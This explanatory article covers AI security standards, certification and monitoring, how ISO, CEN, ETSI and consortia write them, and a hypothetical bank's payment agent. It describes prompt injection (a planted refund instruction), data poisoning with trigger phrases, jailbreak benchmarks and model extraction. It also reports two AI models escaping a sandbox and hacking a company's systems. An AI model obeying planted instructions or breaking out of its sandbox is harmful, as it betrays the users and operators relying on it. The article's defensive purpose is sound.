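# AI Security Standards and the Choice Between One-Off and Continuous Assurance

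## What do "standard", "certificate" and "assurance" mean for an AI system?

An AI security standard is a published document on how to protect an AI system from attack. A committee of experts agrees the text, organisations follow it, and others check whether they do, sometimes issuing a certificate. Most of the vocabulary for this checking is older than AI. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international dictionary of the field, builds on a handful of terms first meant for certifying manufactured goods. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization and IEC the International Electrotechnical Commission; they publish many standards jointly.) A kettle is much the same six months after it passes a safety test, but an AI system may be a different system by then.

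A hypothetical bank runs a customer-service agent built on a large language model, a kind of AI that reads and writes text. The model takes in a customer's message, looks up passages in the bank's documents and writes a reply. It can also make payments through a software tool. The bank pays an outside vendor for access to the model. In March, an independent firm assesses the agent's security and finds that it meets the requirements.

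### What an attacker can reach

An attacker can target any part of the bank's agent, not just the model, which is a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted. The other parts are the training data, much of which developers of large models collect from the public internet; the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions that the bank's developers place ahead of every conversation; the retrieved documents; the connected tools; and the hosting platform, meaning the servers and accounts on which everything runs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, covers most of these parts but leaves attacks on the platform to ordinary computer security. A full assessment of the agent therefore needs expertise in both machine-learning attacks and ordinary computer security.

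Four attacks are particular to AI systems:

- Data poisoning: the attacker inserts or alters some of the data from which the model learns, for example so that it misbehaves whenever a chosen phrase appears.
- Evasion: the attacker leaves the model alone and alters an input so that the model gets it wrong. Altered images have led vision systems to take stop signs for speed-limit signs.
- Indirect prompt injection: the attacker hides instructions in material that the system will fetch for itself, such as a web page, and the model acts on them.
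- Model theft, or "model extraction" in the NIST catalogue: the attacker sends the model many queries and uses the answers to work out its design and parameters, or to build a copy that performs about as well. (An intruder on the vendor's servers could simply copy the file.)

Indirect prompt injection is the attack most relevant to the bank. If the agent's document search covers a partner company's help pages, someone could add a line to one of them telling the agent to refund 900 euros to a certain account. The attack can work because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. The harm depends on the other parts of the system. Without the payment tool, the same model might give a customer false information, but it could not move money. A test of the vendor's model alone would therefore miss much of what matters to the bank.

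The bank also cannot get a proof that the agent is safe. Modern cryptography often uses algorithms whose security can be proved under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no such proofs. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work. A passed test is evidence about the attacks the testers tried, but a new attack technique may still defeat the defence.

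### Standards, requirements and guidance

ISO/IEC (2021) define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A standard is not binding unless a law or contract makes it so, for instance if the bank's agreement with its vendor refers to it.

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, and an organisation that departs from it cannot claim to conform. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the committee thinks particularly suitable, though an organisation may choose another. A document made up only of recommendations is guidance. The bank can learn a good deal from it but cannot be certified against it, because it contains no requirements to meet. ISO's *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* divides one large family of standards this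 way, classing the requirements for quality management as Type A and the guidelines for applying them as Type B.

Two of the drafting rules affect AI security standards. Under the first, every requirement must be objectively verifiable, which rules out phrases such as "sufficiently strong". "The agent shall be secure" would fail this rule, but "the agent shall not start a payment that the customer has not confirmed" could meet it. Under the second, a committee may not specify a product's stability, reliability or lifetime if no known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. There is no quick test for whether an agent will still resist attack in a year, so a committee can either require what a tester can check today or require the organisation to keep checking.

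Product standards and management-system standards are easy to confuse. A product standard sets requirements for the product itself, while a management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, such as who is responsible for a risk and what happens after a mistake. The main management-system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO presents as the first international standard with requirements for an AI management system, open to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI.

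ISO 9001, the older standard for quality management, has caused enough misunderstanding on this point that ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), then the world association of the bodies that vet certifiers, issued a joint statement, *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*. According to the statement, certification should give confidence that a company can consistently supply products that meet the requirements. It does not mean that the product itself is certified, or that every item will conform. Similarly, if the bank earns a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor has found a working process for managing the risks of its AI. The certificate does not show whether the agent would obey a planted instruction, which can only be found out by testing the agent.

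A minimum checklist is much shorter than a typical standard. It names a few measures that every organisation in scope is expected to have, such as a log of each action the agent takes through a tool, or a second login step for staff who can edit the system prompt. It appeals to small firms because they can work through it without hiring anyone.

### Who checks, and what comes out

ISO/IEC defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and adds that it can also show that they are not. *European Standards and conformity assessment*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), divides the work into five steps, which would run roughly as follows for the bank in March. In selection, the assessor decides which requirements apply and which version of the agent to examine, and draws a sample of conversations. In determination, the assessor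 gathers evidence by planting instructions in documents, reading logs and talking to staff. Review is a check on whether that evidence is adequate. The decision is the conclusion that the agent does or does not conform, and attestation is issuing a statement that it does.

The maker can check its own product (a first-party check), a customer can check what it buys (second-party), or a body that is independent of the maker and has no interest as a user can do the check (third-party). The bank is a first party when its staff test its own agent, and a second party when they test the vendor's model before signing a contract. A consultant who works on the bank's behalf and under its control still counts as the bank. ISO/IEC also classes regulators that protect consumers as second parties, because they represent users' interests.

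A European standard generally does not specify whether the maker, the purchaser or an independent body should check conformity. CEN requires committees to write standards that any of the three could use, and to put any demand for a particular kind of checker in a separate document. It allows exceptions where an EU law calls for them. The instructions for checking belong in what ISO/IEC call a conformity assessment scheme, a set of rules that identifies the requirements and sets out the method of assessment. This separation helps anyone who wants more frequent assessments, because a scheme's timetable could change without a change to the standard.

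The final statement is called a declaration if the maker issues it and a certificate if an independent body does. A certificate holds only within a stated scope, which might be one version of the agent or one department of the bank. ISO/IEC describe such statements as a way to convey assurance, but add that this assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, which is the job of separate certification bodies. An accreditation body can confirm that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in particular activities. Accreditation to audit management systems therefore does not show that a firm can attack a language model. Accreditation is generally optional, and ISO warns against assuming that a certifier without it is disreputable. At the international level, IAF ceased to exist on 1 January 2026,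 according to a notice on its *What is certification?* (2021), and the Global Accreditation Cooperation has taken over its role.

A seal is a mark on a website or box that signals to customers that the product or company passed some check. Its basis may be a certificate from an accredited body or only the company's own declaration. A customer who sees a seal beside the bank's chat window cannot tell what was checked or when unless the bank provides that information.

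### When the checking happens

The March assessment, taken alone, is a point-in-time assessment because its evidence describes the agent on one date or over a few weeks. The simplest extension is to repeat it at fixed intervals, such as every March. Certifiers call repeated checks that keep a certificate valid "surveillance". ISO/IEC also provide for the issuing body to suspend or withdraw a certificate when the requirements are no longer met.

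An assessment can also follow a change or an incident instead of a fixed schedule. Such event-triggered reassessment requires somebody to notice the change and decide whether it is large enough to require a reassessment, which is harder when the change happens at a supplier. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at workshops held in 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation said it was difficult to keep up with rapid releases from vendors.

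In continuous assessment, software repeatedly measures the deployed system against set thresholds, and each round updates the system's conformity status. The European standards body ETSI has specified one such method, called CABCA. Everyday use of the word "continuous" is looser. One workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?", and others wondered whether time or events should trigger each assessment. Here, a nightly test counts as continuous, although it leaves gaps of a day. The four timings can also be combined, so the bank could run nightly tests, reassess after each change of model and bring in an outside auditor once a year.

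### Why monitoring is not yet assurance

Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any type of measurement of a system in use. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a claim about the system is true. The difference is easy to overlook when a dashboard is full of figures.

Suppose the bank's software tests a copy of the agent with 1,000 planted instructions every night, and last night the agent followed four. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the bank claims. If it claims that no planted instruction can start a payment, someone has to look at the four cases. The claim is false if any of them started a payment, even though 99.6 per cent of the attempts failed, but it still stands if all four made the agent misstate a branch's opening hours. That person must also judge whether the nightly attempts resemble what real attackers try and whether they test every connected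 tool.

In CEN's terms, monitoring performs the determination step, but review, decision and attestation must still follow. People can do part of the judging beforehand by setting thresholds that software applies each night, and continuous assessment relies on this. But somebody has to choose those thresholds and be able to defend them, and it is unclear whether many organisations can yet do so. Participants in the NIST workshops pointed to the lack of agreed performance baselines and of reliable correct answers for scoring a system's output. They also asked how monitoring differs from an audit, which Rao and colleagues list as an open question. Their material comes from three workshops with more than 250 participants and from 87 papers, so it is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how often monitoring misses a real attack.

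By September, the vendor has replaced the model behind the agent with a newer one, and the bank has connected a second tool that lets the agent change customers' contact details. The payment tool and document search still work as they did in the spring, and the same staff follow the same procedures. Nobody has repeated the assessment. What does the March result still show, and about which parts of the agent?

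## How do ISO, IEEE and the European bodies write an AI security standard?

The March result can be no more current than the requirements the assessor used, which a committee may have begun writing years earlier. Suppose the bank's head of security finds nothing in the standard about agents that can make payments, and wants the committee to add a requirement. Whom she has to persuade and how long she will wait depend on which body publishes the standard.

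Most of these bodies work by consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest. A committee can outvote an objector, but it must first consider the objection and try to resolve it, which takes up much of the time spent writing a standard.

### Who votes

At ISO and IEC, each country votes through one national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or the British Standards Institution (BSI) in the UK. Two subcommittees of a joint ISO/IEC committee on information technology do most of the work on AI security. SC 42 covers AI and wrote ISO/IEC 42001, while SC 27 covers information security and wrote ISO/IEC 27090, a guide to attacks on AI systems. The bank's head of security has no vote in either, but if the bank is German, she can join the DIN committee that follows SC 27's work and try to get her proposal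 into Germany's comments.

A project starts when enough national bodies vote for it and promise to send experts. A working group of those experts writes drafts and circulates them within the subcommittee for comment. The Draft International Standard then goes to all the national bodies for a vote. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that they had three months to vote on a draft about keeping logs of AI systems. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the subcommittee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the working group then makes technical changes, the national bodies vote again on a Final Draft. They can accept or reject this text but cannot change its technical content, so an attack discovered during the final vote cannot be addressed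 until the next edition.

IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association, and countries play no part in its votes. Its standards board authorises a project, normally for up to four years, and a working group writes the draft. In some projects each individual has a vote, and in others each company, university or agency has one. A separate ballot group then votes on the finished draft. At least 75 per cent of the group must return a ballot, and at least 75 per cent of the yes and no votes must be yes. The working group must respond to comments and send changes and unresolved objections back to the voters, who may then change their votes. The head of security could vote herself in a project where individuals have votes, which she could not do at ISO.

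Organisations such as companies, government departments and universities join ETSI directly. An ETSI technical committee can approve a Technical Specification (TS) by itself. A European Standard (EN) also needs the votes of national standards bodies, which are weighted by country under ETSI's rules (ETSI, 2026). The "TS" or "EN" at the front of an ETSI document therefore shows whether only the members of one committee agreed to it or Europe's national standards bodies did too.

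CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC consist of 34 national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write AI standards, including those that support the EU's AI Act. Its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen had around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries, ETUC reported the following month. Once a working group has a draft, the committee sends it out for public enquiry. For a standard on quality management, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the countries had 12 weeks to vote and comment, while 17 partner and liaison organisations, including trade unions and consumer groups, could comment but not vote. The working group then deals with the comments, and normally the countries vote again in the formal vote. On JTC 21's draft about risk management, one working group had to go through more than 400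 requests to reconsider earlier decisions.

The European Commission has no vote in JTC 21 but has a great deal of influence, because it requests the standards and decides whether to cite them in the EU's Official Journal, which gives them legal effect. In a 2026 account of its role, the Commission listed seven officials who attend as observers and explain the law to the experts. It maintained that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content. The formal rules do forbid this, but a committee that wants its text cited has good reason to write what the Commission will accept. In autumn 2025 the working group on cybersecurity gave the Commission a preview of its draft. The Commission found that the draft did not meet the requirements for citation, and the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite.

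The Commission also considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could meet the AI Act's quality management rules, but decided against it because the standard and the Act use different concepts of "risk" and their management systems have different aims. JTC 21 therefore wrote its own standard, EN 18286. European countries vote in both the global and the European committee, which many experts regard as "two bites at the cherry", according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy*.

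NIST, a US government agency, writes its documents without a ballot. Its staff write a draft, often with outside co-authors, and usually publish it for anyone to comment on, including the bank's head of security. The staff then decide what to change. This can be fast. NIST published an edition of its catalogue of attacks in January 2024 and replaced it in March 2025. But no country or company has agreed to the result, and NIST's guidance on AI does not by itself bind private firms.

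### Two documents from start to finish

SC 27 began work on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022, according to *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page on ISO27001security, a specialist website about security standards. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025) dates the draft for public comment to April 2025 and gives 9 July 2025 as the German deadline. The standard was published on 14 October 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute. The process took between three years nine months and four years nine months, depending on the month in which work began. About 18 months of that came after the draft was ready for public comment.

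The UK's code of practice moved much faster. It grew out of guidelines for secure AI development that the British and American cyber agencies published in November 2023. The UK government opened a consultation on a draft code in May 2024 and published the final code on 31 January 2025. According to *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (ETSI, 2025), ETSI's committee on securing AI completed its version, the technical specification TS 104 223, 74 days later, on 15 April.

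Turning the specification into a European Standard took about eight months more. The catalogue entry for the draft, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), lists a text from September 2025 and a public enquiry that closed on 30 November. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from the British technology trade association techUK, puts the release of the standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025, but ETSI's press release (2026) is dated 14 January 2026. December is the better date for the standard itself, because Estonia's standards body lists it as valid from 31 December. The European Standard therefore came about 11 months after the UK code.

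ETSI published four or five times as fast as ISO mainly because it started with a finished code on which the UK government had already consulted, while SC 27 started with no agreed text. Counted from the guidelines of November 2023, the British and European route took about 25 months, which is still roughly half the time ISO/IEC 27090 took. The documents also differ in size. The draft of EN 304 223 is 16 pages long, whereas ISO/IEC 27090 has about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen attacks, plus three annexes.

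Publishing the technical specification first also helped. Organisations could use it from April 2025, while the national bodies were still considering the European Standard, and those that did would have recognised its principles in the later text. The bank could have put the specification into a supplier contract that summer.

### How a voluntary text comes to bind people

A contract is the simplest way to make the standard binding. Once the bank's agreement with its vendor refers to EN 304 223, every "shall" in the standard becomes a contractual duty, whether or not the vendor voted for the text or knew about the committee. In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, Hall, writing for the UK government department behind the code, recommends using the standard as a common baseline for supplier requirements and procurement.

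Procurement works the same way on a larger scale. When a ministry names a standard in a tender, every firm that wants the work has to take notice of it. EU procurement rules soften this somewhat, since a public buyer who names a standard must also accept an equivalent solution. An insurer can apply similar pressure by asking, before setting a price, whether the bank follows a particular standard. If the bank wrongly answers yes, the insurer may have grounds to refuse a claim. Hall's list describes what the standard is meant to enable but gives no figures on how many buyers have adopted it.

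The law can give a standard more weight than any single buyer can. The Commission published the reference to EN 18286 in the Official Journal under a decision dated 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A company that follows the standard is now presumed to meet the matching part of the AI Act. It may still choose another method, but must then show that the method is good enough. The EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though private organisations write them.

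Legislators have come to depend on the committees in return. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* reports that the amending law gives the late arrival of standards as one reason for the postponement, along with delays in setting up national authorities.

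### The dispute over speed

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver the AI Act standards by August 2025, but in April Euronews (2025) reported that the work would run into 2026. The two organisations said they wanted the standards to reflect the state of the art and have European stakeholders' agreement. The Commission blamed much of the delay on a shortage of technical expertise. According to slides in the files of the Council of the EU, interest in the committee was so high that many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. These explanations are compatible, since a committee can have many members and still lack people who can write a testable requirement for a machine-learning system.

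ISO's pace has critics too. *AI security standard 27090*, an ISO27001security blog post written when the standard was at the final-draft stage, compares the process to a sausage machine and points out that work began in the year ChatGPT appeared. The post objects that the draft concentrates on deliberate attacks, with little on accidents, design flaws or insiders. But it concedes that standardising such a fast-moving field is extremely difficult, and that ISO improves its standards from one edition to the next.

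The complaint about narrow scope is only partly about speed, since a committee can choose a narrow scope on the first day. Despite the slow process, the working group could add new attacks while drafting. The published standard covers prompt injection, which was named only in September 2022. The more serious problem is the delay between the last technical change and publication, followed by the wait for a second edition.

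In the autumn of 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC moved to speed up work on the AI standards the Commission had requested. On 30 September they stopped registering new JTC 21 projects unrelated to the request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. Two weeks later they took more drastic steps, set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to be published without the formal vote if the countries voted in favour at the enquiry stage. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

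Several of the experts who led the projects objected. According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they wrote that giving the drafts to a hand-picked group broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measure was exceptional and temporary, and that each draft would still go to its working group for final comments and then to a public enquiry open to all national members and stakeholders. The chair of JTC 21 later drew up a plan to carry out the decision while taking the experts' concerns into account.

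If the formal vote is skipped, countries still vote once, at the enquiry, where a majority that dislikes the text can stop it. But they lose the chance to see how the working group has dealt with their comments and to reject the result. Under the new arrangement, those comments wait for the next version, on which JTC 21 is to start work immediately. If three countries voted yes but pointed out that a required security test misses attacks through connected tools, the committee could publish the standard with that weakness, and companies could rely on it until the next version was ready. A further delay, however, would leave companies without any agreed test. Which is worse depends on how soon the next version arrives, and the boards set no date for that.

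The first AI Act standard, EN 18286, was published in July 2026, about 11 months after the original deadline and 21 months after JTC 21 approved the project in October 2024. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, records the "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval" on 11 June 2026, but that label does not show whether the countries voted a second time. The standard is weak evidence that the drafting group was effective, because the experts had already unanimously agreed its text on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting opened. The draft on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, was much further behind. DIN opened its project for the draft in November 2024, but the German public enquiry began only on 15 May 2026 and ran for two months.

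### Who sits on the committees, and who can watch

Large companies can pay several employees to spend years on a standard, which a small charity usually cannot afford. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards in JTC 21. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group asked for the names of the experts' employers and, for consultants, their clients. It also asked for public minutes and working documents, and for a better balance of interests.

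In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. It added that the work needs industrial expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also described its grants to four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. The grants total about 4.2 million euros a year for all their work on standards, not only AI. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management and quality management.

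The questionnaire does not show whether the complainant or the Commission is right, because it counts people and does not measure who writes the text or who has the time to attend every meeting. Its "independents" could also include consultants with technology companies as clients, which is why the complainant wanted to see client lists. The Commission admitted that it holds no official statistics, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so outsiders cannot check either side's claim.

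Under the rules of CEN and CENELEC, working documents should stay within the bodies that take part, and the code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what, or whom they work for, without consent. One reason for such rules is that an engineer may speak more frankly about a weakness in an employer's product if nobody will quote the remark. The Commission instead made the legal argument that the public has no overriding interest in seeing the preparatory papers, because a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard. It also argued that releasing the papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Anyone in a member country may still comment on a draft during the public enquiry, without belonging to the national standards body.

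The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the Court of Justice had ordered access to finished harmonised standards but had never ruled on the minutes or the lists of participants. Her decision came on 25 November 2026, 16 months after the complaint. She found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She said that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to press those bodies for more openness and made a series of suggestions.

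The Ombudsman judged only the Commission's conduct, because her office has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. Her finding of no maladministration therefore does not show that JTC 21 is balanced. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, which can only encourage the standards bodies to follow them, so the minutes may stay closed.

### Paying to read the rules

DIN sold the draft of ISO/IEC 27090 for 74.40 euros or more, and DIN (2026) charged at least 149.80 euros for the draft of the European cybersecurity standard. These sums are small for a bank, but they add up for a student or volunteer who wants to compare several standards, which often refer to one another. Independent security researchers find many of the weaknesses in AI systems, so if the price keeps them from reading a draft, the committee may also miss some useful comments.

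The usual defence of charging for standards is that sales help pay for the organisations that run the committees. ETSI's members contribute to its budget instead, and anyone can download its standards for free, as EVS (2025), the Estonian standards body, notes in its entry for EN 304 223. This solves the access problem but makes ETSI depend on fees from its members, many of which are companies. Avoiding both paywalls and corporate influence would probably require government funding.

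EU courts have already removed part of the paywall. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in favour of two campaigning organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, which had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards. The Court found an overriding public interest in access because these standards form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose them, but only once it has cited them in the Official Journal. On that reasoning, the duty has covered EN 18286 since October 2026. It does not cover ISO/IEC 27090, which has no such legal status, or any draft that the public might still want to comment on.

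### What the time buys

The most tangible benefit of consensus in Europe is a single text. When CEN and CENELEC adopt a European Standard, their members must give it the status of a national standard without alteration, according to the cover of the cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The bank could then use the same requirement with a vendor in Portugal and an assessor in Finland, and a company selling across the EU would not have to meet 27 different national rules on the same point.

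Debate in committee can also improve a requirement. People who build, test and buy AI systems interpret "sufficiently protected" differently, and debate can reveal this before it causes a contract dispute. Companies may also be more willing to follow a standard if their objections have been answered, although nobody has measured this for AI security standards.

But a vote by thirty-four national bodies to accept a defence doesn't show that it stops attacks, and an attacker can defeat it the following week. A committee can reduce this risk by putting only the slow-changing part of a requirement into the standard. For example, the bank's head of security might ask for a rule that organisations must test their agents against currently known attacks on every connected tool, with the attacks listed in a separate document that its publisher can revise every few months.

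## What do industry consortia add?

Industry consortia already publish several lists of current attacks, most of them free, so the bank's head of security does not have to wait for a standards committee to publish one. A consortium here means a group of companies, non-profit organisations or individual experts that writes guidance without asking national standards bodies to vote on it. Most of what consortia write is guidance in ISO's sense, though some consortia call it a standard.

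### How a consortium works

Some consortia are open to almost anyone. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of common software flaws. Anyone can propose a change to its AI Exchange, an online guide to attacks on AI systems and how to defend against them, so the head of security could submit her rule about payments. The Frontier Model Forum, which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded in 2023, restricts its membership. Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group* reported that members must develop and deploy frontier models, roughly the most capable ones. The bank could not join because it only uses a model.

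A few people usually decide what goes into a consortium's text. Three people lead the AI Exchange, for example. They could reject the head of security's proposal without trying to resolve her objection, whereas an ISO committee would have to try. But she could copy the whole guide, add her rule and publish the result, because OWASP has given up its copyright in the text.

Consortia can give their documents away because members and sponsors generally pay the costs. The AI Exchange offers 383 pages free, whereas DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026) lists the final draft of ISO's guide to attacks on AI at 233.60 euros or more.

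Consortia can also move quickly. The chip maker NVIDIA and 36 other organisations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to share tools for securing AI agents. Eight days later it had more than 120 members and had proposed guidelines called SAFE, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). But The Hacker News' *NVIDIA Forms 37-Member Open Secure AI Alliance and Open-Sources NOOA Framework* (2026) found no charter, governing board or delivery schedule in the launch materials. On 14 September the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, announced that the alliance had joined it.

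An incident that July shows the value of updating guidance quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* reported that two OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software, and hacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Volunteers have since added the incident to the AI Exchange's advice on sandboxing agents. ISO/IEC 27090 came out in October, but its final draft dates from June, so the first edition could not take the incident into account.

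### What five consortia have published

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) began in July 2024 as a project of OASIS Open, an older consortium that writes information technology standards. It has more than 45 partner organisations, according to CoSAI's *Addressing what's next in securing enterprise AI*. In January 2026 it published a guide to securing the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting language models to outside tools. If the bank's agent uses the protocol to make payments, this guide is more relevant to the head of security than most of ISO's catalogue. CoSAI's review of its second year lists a second version as coming soon (CoSAI, 2026). In May, CoSAI also published a Shared Responsibility Framework, which covers who is responsible when an AI system goes wrong. The bank and its vendor could use it when they negotiate a contract.

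OWASP's AI Exchange covers attacks through a system's inputs, during its development and on the running system, and how to test for them. OWASP credits one volunteer with a section on "staged commit for irreversible agent actions". For the bank, this would mean the agent could prepare a payment, but the money would not move until a separate step confirmed it. That is close to the requirement the head of security wanted from ISO. Standards committees have also used the guide, which OWASP writes for security staff, developers and lawyers.

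The Frontier Model Forum publishes short papers, such as *Foundational Security Practices* (2024), for companies that build the largest models. Its members also share unpublished information with each other. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect attempts by others to collect their models' answers and use them to copy the models. An outside committee could hardly do this work, because the evidence is in the companies' own records of who sent which queries.

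The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes guidance on cloud computing, released its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. The matrix is a long catalogue of security measures and comes with a questionnaire that a customer such as the bank can send to a vendor.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, publishes benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. In October 2025 it released an early version of a benchmark for jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. Testers make harmful requests plainly, then repeat them using jailbreaks. If a model responded safely to 95 per cent of the plain requests but only 75 per cent of the jailbreak versions, the gap would be 20 percentage points. A developer can use this gap to compare two versions of a model. The benchmark is only a start for the bank, because it does not test the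 agent with its documents or payment tool.

### From the AI Exchange to a formal standard

OWASP has documented unusually well how its text reached the standards committees. Its *AI Exchange Charter* states the project's position as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards", and the project planned to feed its guide into ISO/IEC 27090 and the cybersecurity standard for the EU's AI Act.

The material came partly from Software Improvement Group (SIG), a Dutch firm that assesses software. SIG had its own framework for AI, and according to a SIG press release on PresseBox, the Exchange uses it. Rob van der Veer, now SIG's chief AI officer, founded the Exchange. He also represented the Netherlands in the JTC 21 working group on cybersecurity, and at first OWASP's influence there depended on him alone. In May 2024 he told OWASP's board that some participants did not take OWASP seriously because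 it was not an official standards organisation (van der Veer, 2024).

OWASP applied in January 2024 to become an official liaison of CEN and CENELEC, and the European countries approved the application after six weeks. For about $700 per working group per year, OWASP can read the group's documents, contribute text and attend meetings, but it cannot vote. The status also allowed van der Veer to bring in colleagues, so the work no longer stopped when he was busy.

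In February 2025 he told the board that OWASP had contributed the Exchange's framework to both standards, as recorded in *OWASP's role in standardization* (van der Veer, 2025). The working group had just approved the European draft and sent it to the Commission and the EU countries for consultation. It is unclear how much of OWASP's material remained after the rewrite that began that autumn.

The version that went to public enquiry in May 2026 has a second link to OWASP. It takes its definition of data poisoning, with small changes, from the draft of ISO/IEC 27090, to which OWASP had also contributed. OWASP may not have written the definition, but a contribution to the ISO text could also reach the European one.

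Seventeen of the Exchange's contributors reviewed the AI Act standard in the summer of 2026. Nine list the United States as their country and two list Nigeria. Neither country has a vote at CEN. The reviewers include employees of OpenAI and the banks BNP Paribas and UBS. A liaison can therefore bring in expertise from outside Europe, but it can also give a large American company another way to comment on a European rule.

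OWASP's *AI Exchange* claims to have "shaped" ISO/IEC 27090 and the European draft. It plausibly did, but it is hard to tell how much. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 27090 had 46 pages, according to DIN, so most of the Exchange cannot be in it. The Exchange's waiver also lets anyone copy the text without giving credit, so a committee could use a paragraph without marking where it came from.

Van der Veer took part in almost every stage. Software Improvement Group's *Rob van der Veer* lists him as an author of ISO/IEC 27090 and the elected co-editor of the European standard. He also helped develop the course and exam for an AI security qualification from EXIN, which certifies IT professionals, according to EXIN's *Bio* (2026). His involvement is useful because he can explain why a paragraph is there. But if he has misjudged a threat, the same error could end up in the guide, both standards and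 the exam, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. The main protection is that national bodies have to vote on the standards, and their experts can object.

### Who founds the body that sets the rules

On 11 August 2026 Trust3 AI, which sells security software for AI agents, announced a consortium to define good practice in using them. Its press release, *AI Trust and Security Consortium (AITSC) Launches to Set Peer-Defined Standards* (2026), describes the consortium as independent and "peer-governed". The consortium plans to have 50 founding members, all senior security or technology staff, who will write control frameworks and set the charter. They will also share incidents and experiences of vendors' products under a confidentiality agreement.

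Trust3 AI reasonably argues that security staff may speak more openly about a failure in a small private group. Maggie Amato, a founding member who used to work at Salesforce and Dell, said she wanted to know what broke at companies like hers and what it cost.

The claim of independence is harder to accept. Trust3 AI issued the release, quoted its own chief executive in it and asked people to apply through its own online form. One of the other two founding members named in the release founded Protegrity, a data-protection company. If the consortium recommends that every firm use a central control point for its agents, it will be recommending the kind of product Trust3 AI sells. The release gives no information on who pays for the consortium, how members vote or whether outsiders can comment on drafts. Members may well answer these questions when they write the charter, but until then the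 bank should treat "independent" as Trust3 AI's description of its own project.

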